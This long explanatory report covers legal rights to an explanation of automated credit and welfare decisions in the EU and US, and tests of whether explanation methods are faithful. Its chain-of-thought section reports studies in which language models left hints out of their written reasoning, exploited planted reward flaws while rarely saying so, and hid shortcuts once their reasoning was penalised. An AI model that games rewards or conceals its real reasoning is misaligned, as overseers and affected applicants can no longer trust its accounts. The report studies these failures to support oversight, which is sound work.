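*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, is the leading case on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency replied that its method was a trade secret and that it had told her enough.

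Dun & Bradstreet had offered CK an odd explanation, saying that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sending her a score that showed very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was inadequate. The company gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligation, so CK went back to court.

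The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert proposed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

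The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". Scholars had argued for years about whether they did, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps to interpret the law. The controller must concisely and intelligibly describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet that standard. In a case like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sums up the test as whether the person can understand which of her data the controller used and how.

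The Court added that the complexity of the operations does not relieve the controller of this duty, so the city could not defend itself by saying that nobody understands large neural networks. A clear and plausible story would not be enough either, because the city has to describe the principles "actually applied".

Dun & Bradstreet could have met this test because it knew its own method, and a city with a points scorecard could too. A city with a foundation model can truthfully state the criteria it told the model to apply, but it can't tell whether the model applied them, a problem that CK's case didn't raise.

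The Court also held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion for trade secrets, such as the Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal one. A controller that wants to keep something secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. This works well for a secret formula but less well for a foundation model, whose parameters would be no more use to a judge than to the city. A judge can read the supplier's instructions to the model and its test results, which would be far more useful.

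### Credit, high-risk systems and the new dates

Borrowers in the EU, but not grant applicants, have a further right under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, not only those that are solely automated, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having a person sign off. The borrower can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

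The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a right to an explanation that might help her. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include deciding on behalf of a public authority who is eligible for essential public assistance, which very probably covers a fund for rent, food and heating.

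Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation, and a commentary from AlgoSoc argues that its effect may be limited because the GDPR already provides a similar right. Article 86 could matter most where a caseworker takes a real part in the decision, since the GDPR right may not apply there. According to a manual for businesses from the Austrian Social Ministry (2025), people often need such an explanation before they can claim compensation or sue.

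Our applicant can't use Article 86 yet. The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, but no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) concluded, when the delay was still a proposal, that the article would have no practical effect until then.

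The Act will cover systems already in use on 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that installed its model in November 2027 might therefore not have to give Article 86 explanations until August 2030, more than two and a half years later. The GDPR would still apply during that time, and the city could have to comply with the Act sooner if a redesign counted as significant.

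The practical details are also unfinished. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to issue final ones. Several member states had not yet appointed all their supervisory authorities.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whatever method they use to decide. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender either to state its reasons or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender must give its principal reasons and make them specific, so it may not simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

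The duty is narrower than the European one in some ways. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without saying why it counted against the applicant, and suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. But the reasons have to be factors the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it would look strange. If a lender's model counted something odd in a bank statement against an applicant, the lender would have to identify that factor and tell her.

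The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, applied it directly to opaque models in a 2022 circular. It said that lenders who can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal can't use the complexity of their technology as an excuse. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. Guidance like this may not stay in place, since the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons is in the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on guidance.

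Hardship grants aren't credit, so an American city would have to check other laws, such as state law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but the state's attorney general confirmed after a federal lawsuit that he would not enforce it while a replacement was on the way, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A federal executive order against state AI laws adds to the uncertainty.

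The new law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, the legislature replaced most of the broad governance duties and impact assessments with disclosures, explanations after an adverse outcome, a right to correct data, and meaningful human review. "Materially influence" is a lower threshold than "solely", so the law would still cover a system if a caseworker signed off on the decision.

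| Rule | When it applies | What the person can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | Explanation, a chance to respond, review of the decision | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
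| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Any refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | Explanation, correction, human review | Due on 1 January 2027 |

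### What regulators, courts and lawyers have accepted

Several controllers have already lost cases because their explanations were too vague. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, examined disputes before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They found disagreement about when the right applies, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests. They expect the same questions to arise under Article 86, which also leaves them open.

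In Berlin, a bank's algorithm rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high, regular income and a good credit score. When the customer asked why, the bank sent general information about its scoring, unrelated to the case. Berlin's data protection commissioner fined the bank €300,000 in May 2023. The bank should have told the customer which data and factors it had used and which criteria had led to the refusal.

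A month earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled in favour of drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. It ordered the companies to explain the main factors behind several automated decisions and didn't let them refuse by making a general appeal to trade secrets. The hardship fund's caseworkers could face similar questions.

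These companies gave too little information about systems they could probably have described much better. None of the cases shows how a court would treat a controller that had honestly tried to explain its model and failed, though *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests that trying would not be enough.

Explanation software may not help as much as a vendor promises. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several technical explanations of an automated credit decision. One type came from SHAP, which assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to the prediction. Another was contrastive, showing similar applicants who had received a different result. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers couldn't say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts cared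 most about whether an explanation would help a person use her rights.

The study is based on nine questionnaires and six interviews with hand-picked participants, and the researchers designed it while the AI Act was still a draft, so it doesn't show how a court would rule today. But the participants worked on AI and law, and if they struggled with the charts, a hardship applicant would be unlikely to do better.

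### Whether a model has the kind of reasons that law wants

Better charts may not solve the problem. An official applies to the facts a rule that existed before the application and holds for everybody, so the applicant can dispute the rule, the facts or the arithmetic. Nobody can point to such a rule in a trained model. If someone translates the model's statistical patterns into legal reasons, the applicant may be reading reasons that played no part in the refusal.

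In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale drew on similar doubts to argue that a right to an explanation was probably not the remedy people were looking for. They also worried that such a right burdens individuals, who have little time or expertise to use it.

The usual reply is that the law doesn't require a complete causal account. A judge explains a decision without reporting what went on in her brain. The Court of Justice of the EU derived the right to an explanation from its purpose, which is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) similarly treats an explanation as an answer to a question that helps its audience understand, and notes that legal explanations may go beyond causes. For instance,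 our applicant needs to know which documents the city considered and who can change the decision, and neither is a fact about the model's mechanism.

So a partial account can be enough. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed telling people what would have had to be different for the result to change, which doesn't require examining the model's inner workings. The Court's remark about varying the data is very close to this proposal.

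The reply shows that the city may leave out most of the mechanism, but not that it may be wrong about the part it includes. Suppose the city tells our applicant that her rent arrears were too small, when the model had disregarded her payslip. She'll spend a week collecting letters from her landlord, and the panel will learn nothing new. A false explanation can make it harder for her to contest the refusal than no explanation would, because it leads her to collect the wrong evidence.

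Vendors shouldn't claim that a particular explanation method makes a system lawful. Sovrano and colleagues scored ten common methods against the AI Act's requirements and warned that even a high score does not prove compliance. The city has to test separately whether such methods show what a model really did.

### One refusal, two letters

Suppose our applicant gives up on the grant and asks a bank in the EU for a loan of €600. The bank uses a foundation model that reads her application form and three months of bank statements and gives her a score from 0 to 100. The bank lends at 60 or above, and nobody looks at files that score lower. She scores 48, and she asks why. The bank could reply like this:

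> We assess applications with an advanced artificial intelligence model with more than 100 billion parameters. It weighs a wide range of financial information objectively. Your score was 48 and the minimum is 60. We cannot tell you more, because the model is our supplier's confidential property.

This letter would fail the Court's test even if everything in it were true, because it doesn't say which of her data the bank used or how a change in them would have affected the result. Knowing the size of the model doesn't help her. If the bank wants to rely on its supplier's secrets, it has to submit them to the authority or a court, not just cite them to her. The letter would also fail in the United States, because a low score isn't a specific reason.

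To write a better one, the bank has to investigate. Its log shows that the model received the form and all the statements. The statements show two missed rent payments and three payments of €150 from her sister. A member of staff makes copies of the file, changes one thing in each, and runs every copy 20 times on the version of the model that refused her.

| Version of the file | Approved, out of 20 runs |
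|---|---|
| Original | 0 |
| Sister's payments marked as gifts | 19 |
| Rent up to date | 17 |
| Different name | 0 |
| Different neighbourhood | 0 |

Now the bank can write this:

> We refused your application for a loan of €600. An automated system made the decision, and no member of staff took part in it. The system used your application form and your bank statements for the last three months, which show two missed rent payments and three payments of €150 from your sister. Your file doesn't show whether you have to pay your sister back. We tested your application again with some details changed. The system approved the loan in 19 tests out of 20 when we marked your sister's payments as gifts, and in 17 out of 20 when we showed your rent as up to date. If the payments were gifts, you can send us a short note from your sister. If anything else in your file is wrong, or you disagree with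 us, you can tell us. A member of staff who has the power to approve the loan will then look at your application again. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

A court would probably accept this letter, because it tells the applicant which data the bank used, what would have changed the result and exactly what to send. The bank has also offered her the human review that the Consumer Credit Directive requires. The letter rightly doesn't claim that the model mistook the payments for loans, since the bank only knows that the answer changed when it added the word "gift".

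The letter also has a weakness, because the bank tested only the four changes somebody thought of. If the model had reacted to the layout of one particular bank's statements, the lender might have missed this and sent a confident letter that left out a cause of the refusal. "The procedure and principles actually applied" could cover more than a handful of tests can reveal, and no court has yet ruled on how many tests are enough.

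For a scorecard, the same letter takes a minute to write and needs no tests.

### Evidence that somebody else holds

The bank could investigate only because it had a log, access to a running copy of the old version of the model, and permission to test it. A customer of a large AI company may have none of these. The city owes our applicant the explanation, but its supplier, or the developer behind the supplier, holds much of the evidence.

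The AI Act will narrow this gap but not close it. Sovrano and colleagues describe three layers of duties for high-risk systems. First, the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must prepare detailed technical documentation. Second, it must give deployers instructions that cover the system's limits and how to interpret its output. Third, the deployer must explain individual decisions to the people affected. The documentation and instructions describe the system in general, so a city could receive every document the Act requires and still find nothing about one applicant's payslip.

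Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs. The 2026 amendments from the European Parliament and Council made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the agreement is meant to help the provider meet its own obligations, and the city isn't a party to it. Under the same article, if a city tries to save money by using a general-purpose AI system that wasn't sold for this use to decide grant applications, the city can become the provider and take on all the provider's duties.

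So the city has to get what it needs through its contract, before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale:

- Logs of every run, including the text that each service received and passed on, the supplier's own instructions to the model, the model version, the settings and the output. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs that deployers control. Appeals can take longer, so the contract should keep the logs until the last of them is over.
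- A fixed model version that stays available for tests as long as anyone can still challenge its decisions.
- Written notice of any change to the model or its instructions, early enough for the city to run its own sample of files through the new version, and a right to leave if the results get worse.
- Access for the city's auditors, and no confidentiality clause that would stop the city from giving material to a court or a data protection authority. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a city that wants to protect a supplier's secret has to be able to hand it over.
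- Help with individual explanations, within a deadline. The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to answer a request, so a supplier that takes six weeks to reply is too slow.

The March 2025 version of the EU's model contractual clauses for public bodies that buy AI is a good starting point. The clauses are voluntary and come in a full form for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They cover record-keeping and audits, and they oblige the supplier to help the public body explain a particular result to the person affected, at least by identifying the key factors and the changes to the input that would have changed the outcome. This duty is very close to the test that the Court of Justice adopted.

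The clauses leave matters such as price, intellectual property and liability to the main contract. The city should also state the fixed version explicitly in that contract, because a hosted model can change without a new delivery. It should also require the supplier to show how it identified the "key factors". Otherwise the supplier can run an explanation tool, send the chart and claim to have met its obligation.

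A contract can't transfer the duty itself, because the city remains the controller whatever its supplier has promised. Colorado's new law goes further and voids contract terms that indemnify a party for its own violations, according to another briefing on Mondaq.

A supplier also can't hand over knowledge that it doesn't have. The city could check for this problem with a small test during the tender. It could give each bidder 20 old applications, with the names removed, and ask for a recommendation on each, a draft letter for every refusal, and the tests each letter is based on. Caseworkers who know those files can then check whether the letters name the right documents and whether an applicant could act on them. A bidder that can't produce such letters while competing for the contract is unlikely to produce them later for an applicant with a one-month deadline.

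## Testing whether the explanations on offer are true

A bidder could draft 20 letters that name all the right documents and still be wrong about why its model refused anyone. Caseworkers can check a letter against the file but not against the model's calculation, so the city also needs to test whether an explanation matches what the model did.

A supplier can offer scores for the input features (the separate facts or phrases in a file), reasons the model writes itself, or a reading of the model's internal activity. Researchers have tested all three, and a city can repeat some of the tests on its own files.

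### Scores for input features

LIME gets its scores by fitting a simple formula around one case. SHAP produced some of the charts that puzzled the legal experts in the study by State and colleagues. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

To calculate a Shapley value, one starts from a baseline applicant and swaps in the real applicant's features one at a time, noting how far the output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features came earlier, so one does this for every possible order and takes the average. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

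φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the real applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The scores always add up to the difference between the real applicant's result and the baseline's, which is a large part of their appeal.

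Suppose two banks use simple models. One refuses a loan if the applicant has both low savings and a missed payment. The other refuses if the applicant has either. One applicant has low savings and a missed payment, so both banks refuse her. The baseline is somebody with neither problem, and a refusal counts as 1.

| | Refuses if both are true | Refuses if either is true |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither problem | 0 | 0 |
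| Output with low savings only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with a missed payment only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both problems | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of low savings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the missed payment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result once she makes up the payment | Loan | Refusal |

At the "both" bank, the first problem added changes nothing and the second moves the output from 0 to 1. At the "either" bank, the first moves the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing. Each problem therefore scores 0 in one order and 1 in the other, for an average of 0.5 at each bank. Yet if she makes up the missed payment, only the "both" bank will lend to her.

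The scores correctly measure each problem's average contribution, but she wants to know what to fix, and she can't determine that from the average.

A cruder method removes one feature at a time and records what happens. It distinguishes the banks, because each problem scores 1 at the "both" bank and 0 at the "either" bank. But someone who saw the two zeros would conclude that neither problem mattered, even though either one was enough for a refusal. To find the rule, one has to change the problems separately and together.

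With text, researchers can test scores by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the decision changes. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports this test on several language models that give only a decision. Shapley-based scores were clearly better at identifying the words that drove decisions than scores from removing one word at a time, so they contain real information about a model.

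Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, though. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, and a hardship file contains thousands of words, so in practice SHAP tries a sample of the combinations. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) attributes the lack of research on SHAP for language models that classify cases to the computation it requires. The mathematical guarantees also assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which language models often don't. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that some ways of applying Shapley values to language models lose guarantees that others keep.

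### When the methods disagree

An explanation depends on which of many scoring methods the supplier chooses. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a bankruptcy counting towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

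The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more about text than about tables of facts about people. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 words each scored highest. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, but the other four methods mostly disagreed strongly with one another. In a separate exercise, people who worked with or studied such tools had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

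These models were older and much smaller than the one the city would buy, but the problem remains in later work. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-scoring system from 32,581 loan applications and explained it with SHAP and LIME. The two methods had eight of their ten most important features in common but agreed only weakly on the order. A bank that had to give an applicant its four principal reasons could easily have given different ones depending on which tool it used.

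Even the way someone records a fact can change the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced people's exact ages with age bands without changing the classifier. Predictions changed for at most 5.8% of people. But in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP scores changed a lot while the prediction stayed the same. LIME's scores were less sensitive to the bands, but they varied more when the researchers reran LIME. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) similarly finds that two models of different types can make the same predictions and still get different SHAP scores.

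*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that two methods often calculate different quantities, so disagreement between them is expected and doesn't always mean that one has failed. For example, they may use different baselines. Nearly everyone who applies to the hardship fund has low savings, so savings will contribute little to a result measured against the average applicant, but they could contribute a great deal to one measured against the average city resident. Both scores could be right, but an applicant who receives only one won't know which comparison the city made. The city should therefore compare methods only after giving them the same baseline and features. If a method's scores still change from one run to the next, the method itself is unstable.

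A high score is also no evidence that a feature should count. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) reviews results in which popular methods gave importance to features unrelated to the outcome. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a corrected version of SHAP's scores, but the standard version is still used almost everywhere.

### Why a strange explanation doesn't prove a mistake

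In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove that a rejected loan applicant generally can't use an accurate tool's explanation to get the refusal overturned, even if the explanation looks absurd. It might show, for example, that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances.

Their proofs cover three popular methods. LIME may show that a feature counts in the wrong direction. A counterfactual explanation may describe an almost identical person whom the model would have approved. An "anchor", a set of facts that nearly always leads to the same result in similar cases, may contradict what everyone regards as a sufficient reason for the opposite result. In each case the applicant can conclude at most that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her own case, which is true of almost every model. If two nearly identical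 people get different results when they should have had the same one, the mistake could be the other person's approval. A tiny difference can also justify different results, as when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18.

Freiesleben and two colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the decision and wants to know what to change in her life. If she wants to contest the decision, she thinks it is wrong and needs evidence against it. The researchers identify three kinds of evidence that, by the decision maker's own standards, should overturn a decision.

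Wrong information is the most obvious kind. Suppose the model used a figure of 95 days since our applicant lost her job, but the true figure is 88. If the model approves her with the correct figure, the refusal must be overturned. To find this out, she needs to see what information the model used and be able to rerun it with corrections. Another kind is evidence the model did not use, such as a letter from her sister explaining the transfers.

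The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 30 approve an applicant while 70 refuse her. Either the 30 are wrong about her or the 70 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. A city can't train 100 foundation models, but it could reword its instructions to the model in ways that shouldn't matter and see how often the recommendation changes.

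This work is mainly about predictions whose right answer nobody knows in advance, such as whether somebody will repay a loan. The hardship fund's panel, by contrast, can count points, though a tool could still help our applicant by pointing her to the date. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that explanations can be a starting point, which may be enough for her.

Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. He would have a readable model do the reasoning instead. He is right about LIME's formula. But if the city changes one fact in a file and runs the file again, it is testing the model that made the decision, so his criticism doesn't apply to explanations based on such edits.

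### The model's own written reasons

Many current models write a "chain of thought", a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. A supplier can show this text to the caseworker, or ask the model afterwards to justify its recommendation. Either text is much easier to read than a chart of scores and can look just like a good caseworker's notes.

Researchers usually test such explanations by asking a model a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the answer is probably B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude. Misleading hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers that almost never mentioned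 the hints.

Those models had not been specially trained to reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models that had. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a planted flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings its explanations mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

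Newer measurements are more mixed. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models with public weights. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the answer shown to the user did not, and in 11.8%, neither mentioned it. A city that receives only the final answers would miss most of these influences, so its contract should also cover the chain of thought, though the city would still miss more than one in ten.

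*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested eleven models with cues that they had to work out, such as a multiplication problem or a logic puzzle whose solution gave away the answer. Models that need to write down their working to use a cue can't easily hide that they used it. For every combination of model and type of cue, at most 30% of answers followed the cue without mentioning it. The models usually mentioned cues even when they could have worked them out silently.

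This is good news about complicated influences on a decision, but a city should worry more about simple ones. A model can react to a foreign-sounding name or an angry tone without reasoning step by step, so these are the influences that could most easily go unmentioned.

Planted hints can reveal unfaithful reasoning, but they can't prove that a model's explanations are faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model that rarely mentions its hints has a problem, but one that often mentions them may still leave out other influences on its answer. Results on planted hints also may not carry over to ordinary cases. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved models' accounts of themselves by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only two on more general questions.

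*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between faithful reasoning and correct answers, so caseworkers can't assume that the reasons given for a correct recommendation are faithful. It also found that the model tended to be less certain about answers with less faithful support. If the same file gets a grant on some runs and a refusal on others, the city should therefore be especially suspicious of the reasons given.

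Developers can also accidentally make written reasons less faithful. During one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly affected by what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

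This was a small run, and Google didn't use it in any product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A supplier to the city could easily make the same mistake with good intentions. If it trained its model to avoid reasons that caseworkers disliked, such as "the applicant seems disorganised", the reasons would look better but the refusals might not change.

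Some suppliers combine the methods by calculating feature scores and having a language model turn them into a letter. Pratama and Tseng did this for their credit-scoring system, giving a language model the four most important factors in one application and strict instructions about how to describe them. The model wrote that three of the factors had increased the applicant's risk when, according to the scores, they had reduced it. Pratama and Tseng audited only one such letter in detail, and their language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A current model would probably copy the scores more reliably. But a program can easily check the direction of every factor in a letter, and the city should insist that the supplier does so.

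### Looking inside the model

Ideally, the supplier would examine the model's calculation directly rather than rely on the model's own account of it. Circuit tracing is the best-known attempt to do this. Anthropic's researchers published the method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, whose units each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. They drew a diagram, for one prompt at a time, of which units influenced which others, then checked it by interfering with the real model.

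For example, they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The diagram showed a representation of Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the result they had predicted.

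They also looked at how the model added 36 and 59. It used two paths at once, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This explanation was false, even though nobody had planted a hint or given the model any reason to hide anything.

The method had severe limits. The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the diagrams captured only a fraction of the calculation. It could take them hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words. A hardship file runs to many pages, and current frontier models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku was.

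*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits across the field. Much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks, often predicting a single word. A finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together" gives a doctor or an engineer little to act on. Most methods also still need the model's weights, so a city that rents a model over the internet can't use them. Developers can use these methods, and the paper mentions that Anthropic analysed Claude's internal activity during a safety audit in 2025.

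Methods like these work better when somebody knows what to look for. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin test probes, small programs that learn to detect one thing from a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would use a planted hint, and they were as accurate as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. They were more accurate once the model had finished its reasoning. A supplier could perhaps train a probe to detect whether its model responds to an applicant's ethnicity, but it would have to think of that possibility first. Even if the probe found the applicant's ethnicity in the model's internal activity, that wouldn't show that the model had used it.

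Karvonen and colleagues ran a practical test of three newer tools that convert a model's internal activity into descriptions or labelled concepts. They first collected examples of odd behaviour by language models and ran experiments to find the causes. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 out of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two quantities called "max" and "min" in the code, Gemma made the mistake only once in 30. They then asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Claude did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone.

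In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Natural behaviour seems harder to uncover. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but it almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The test used two fairly small open models and excluded methods that interfere with the models' internals, so it doesn't rule out better results from circuit tracing or on larger models. The city still has good reason to give little weight to a screen that lists "financial stress" among the concepts active in a model when it refused someone.

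A developer can sometimes trace a short calculation in a language model, or check a large one for a particular known problem. But no published method can fully explain why a current frontier model refused someone after reading a long file.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

False explanations can do harm because people are often influenced by them. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations could persuade domain experts to accept a racially biased model. They also cite work by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who had people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. That model was readable, so even a faithful explanation can distract people from an error.

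Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. Such over-reliance would be a serious problem for the caseworkers who have 20 minutes for each file, because a tidy paragraph of reasons could make them less likely to open the payslip.

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI system's help, and found this effect when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. This suggests a better design for the hardship fund. The caseworker could see an image of the payslip beside the date the model took from the form, instead of a paragraph about the applicant's "overall financial position". She could check the date in seconds, even if nobody knew how the model had used it.

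Applicants react to explanations too. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports an experiment by two Dublin universities. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. They told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

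Feeling respected accounted for most of the gain in trust. That benefits people who lost their case fairly, and they also avoid a hopeless appeal. But a general description of the AI reduced the wish to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the result. A general description can't help anyone find an error in her own case, so people seem to have become less willing to appeal without learning whether they should. However, they were only imagining the ruling and might be more persistent with their own money at stake.

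As a hypothetical example of what this could do at the hardship fund, suppose the city refuses 4,000 people in a year, 200 of them wrongly, and the panel corrects every wrong refusal it hears about.

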